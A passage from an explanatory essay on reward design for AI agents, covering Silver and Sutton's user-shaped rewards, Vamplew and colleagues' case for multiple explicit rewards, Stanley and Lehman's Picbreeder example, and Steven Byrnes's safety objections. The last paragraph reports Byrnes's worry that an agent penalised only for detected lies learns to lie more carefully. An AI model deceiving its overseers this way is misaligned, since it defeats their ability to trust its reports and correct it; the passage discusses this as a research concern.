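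This removes many of the designer's opinions about method. Choosing the measurements still involves preferences, because somebody has to decide whether an extra hour of sleep matters more than an extra thousand steps. Silver and Sutton give the user a large part in that decision. This is a better answer to critics who object to the designer's values than to critics who object to human values in general.

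In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues replied to the 2021 paper, arguing that a single numerical reward is inadequate for some kinds of intelligence and could be dangerous even where it is adequate. They favour keeping several rewards separate, such as one for income and another for safety, and making the trade-off between them explicit. Other people can then see and challenge that trade-off, though it is still somebody's value judgement.

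Stanley and Lehman's objection goes further, since it applies to any ambitious objective, shaped or sparse. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards a major discovery seldom resemble the discovery. Their best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked and letting a program produce variations. Stanley bred a picture of a car there from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes turned into wheels. Someone who had rewarded resemblance to a car from the start would probably have discarded the face. But human taste guided every generation, so the search still depended on people's preferences even without an objective.

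Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has the opposite worry from the critic. He doubts that anyone knows how to write a reward that would reliably give a powerful agent the values its designer intends. He argues that adjusting the reward in response to user feedback doesn't help if every reward the adjustments could produce leads to dangerous behaviour. He also points out that if a reward depends only on what overseers can detect, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. A designer who penalises lying because they value honesty could still end up with an agent that learns to lie more carefully.
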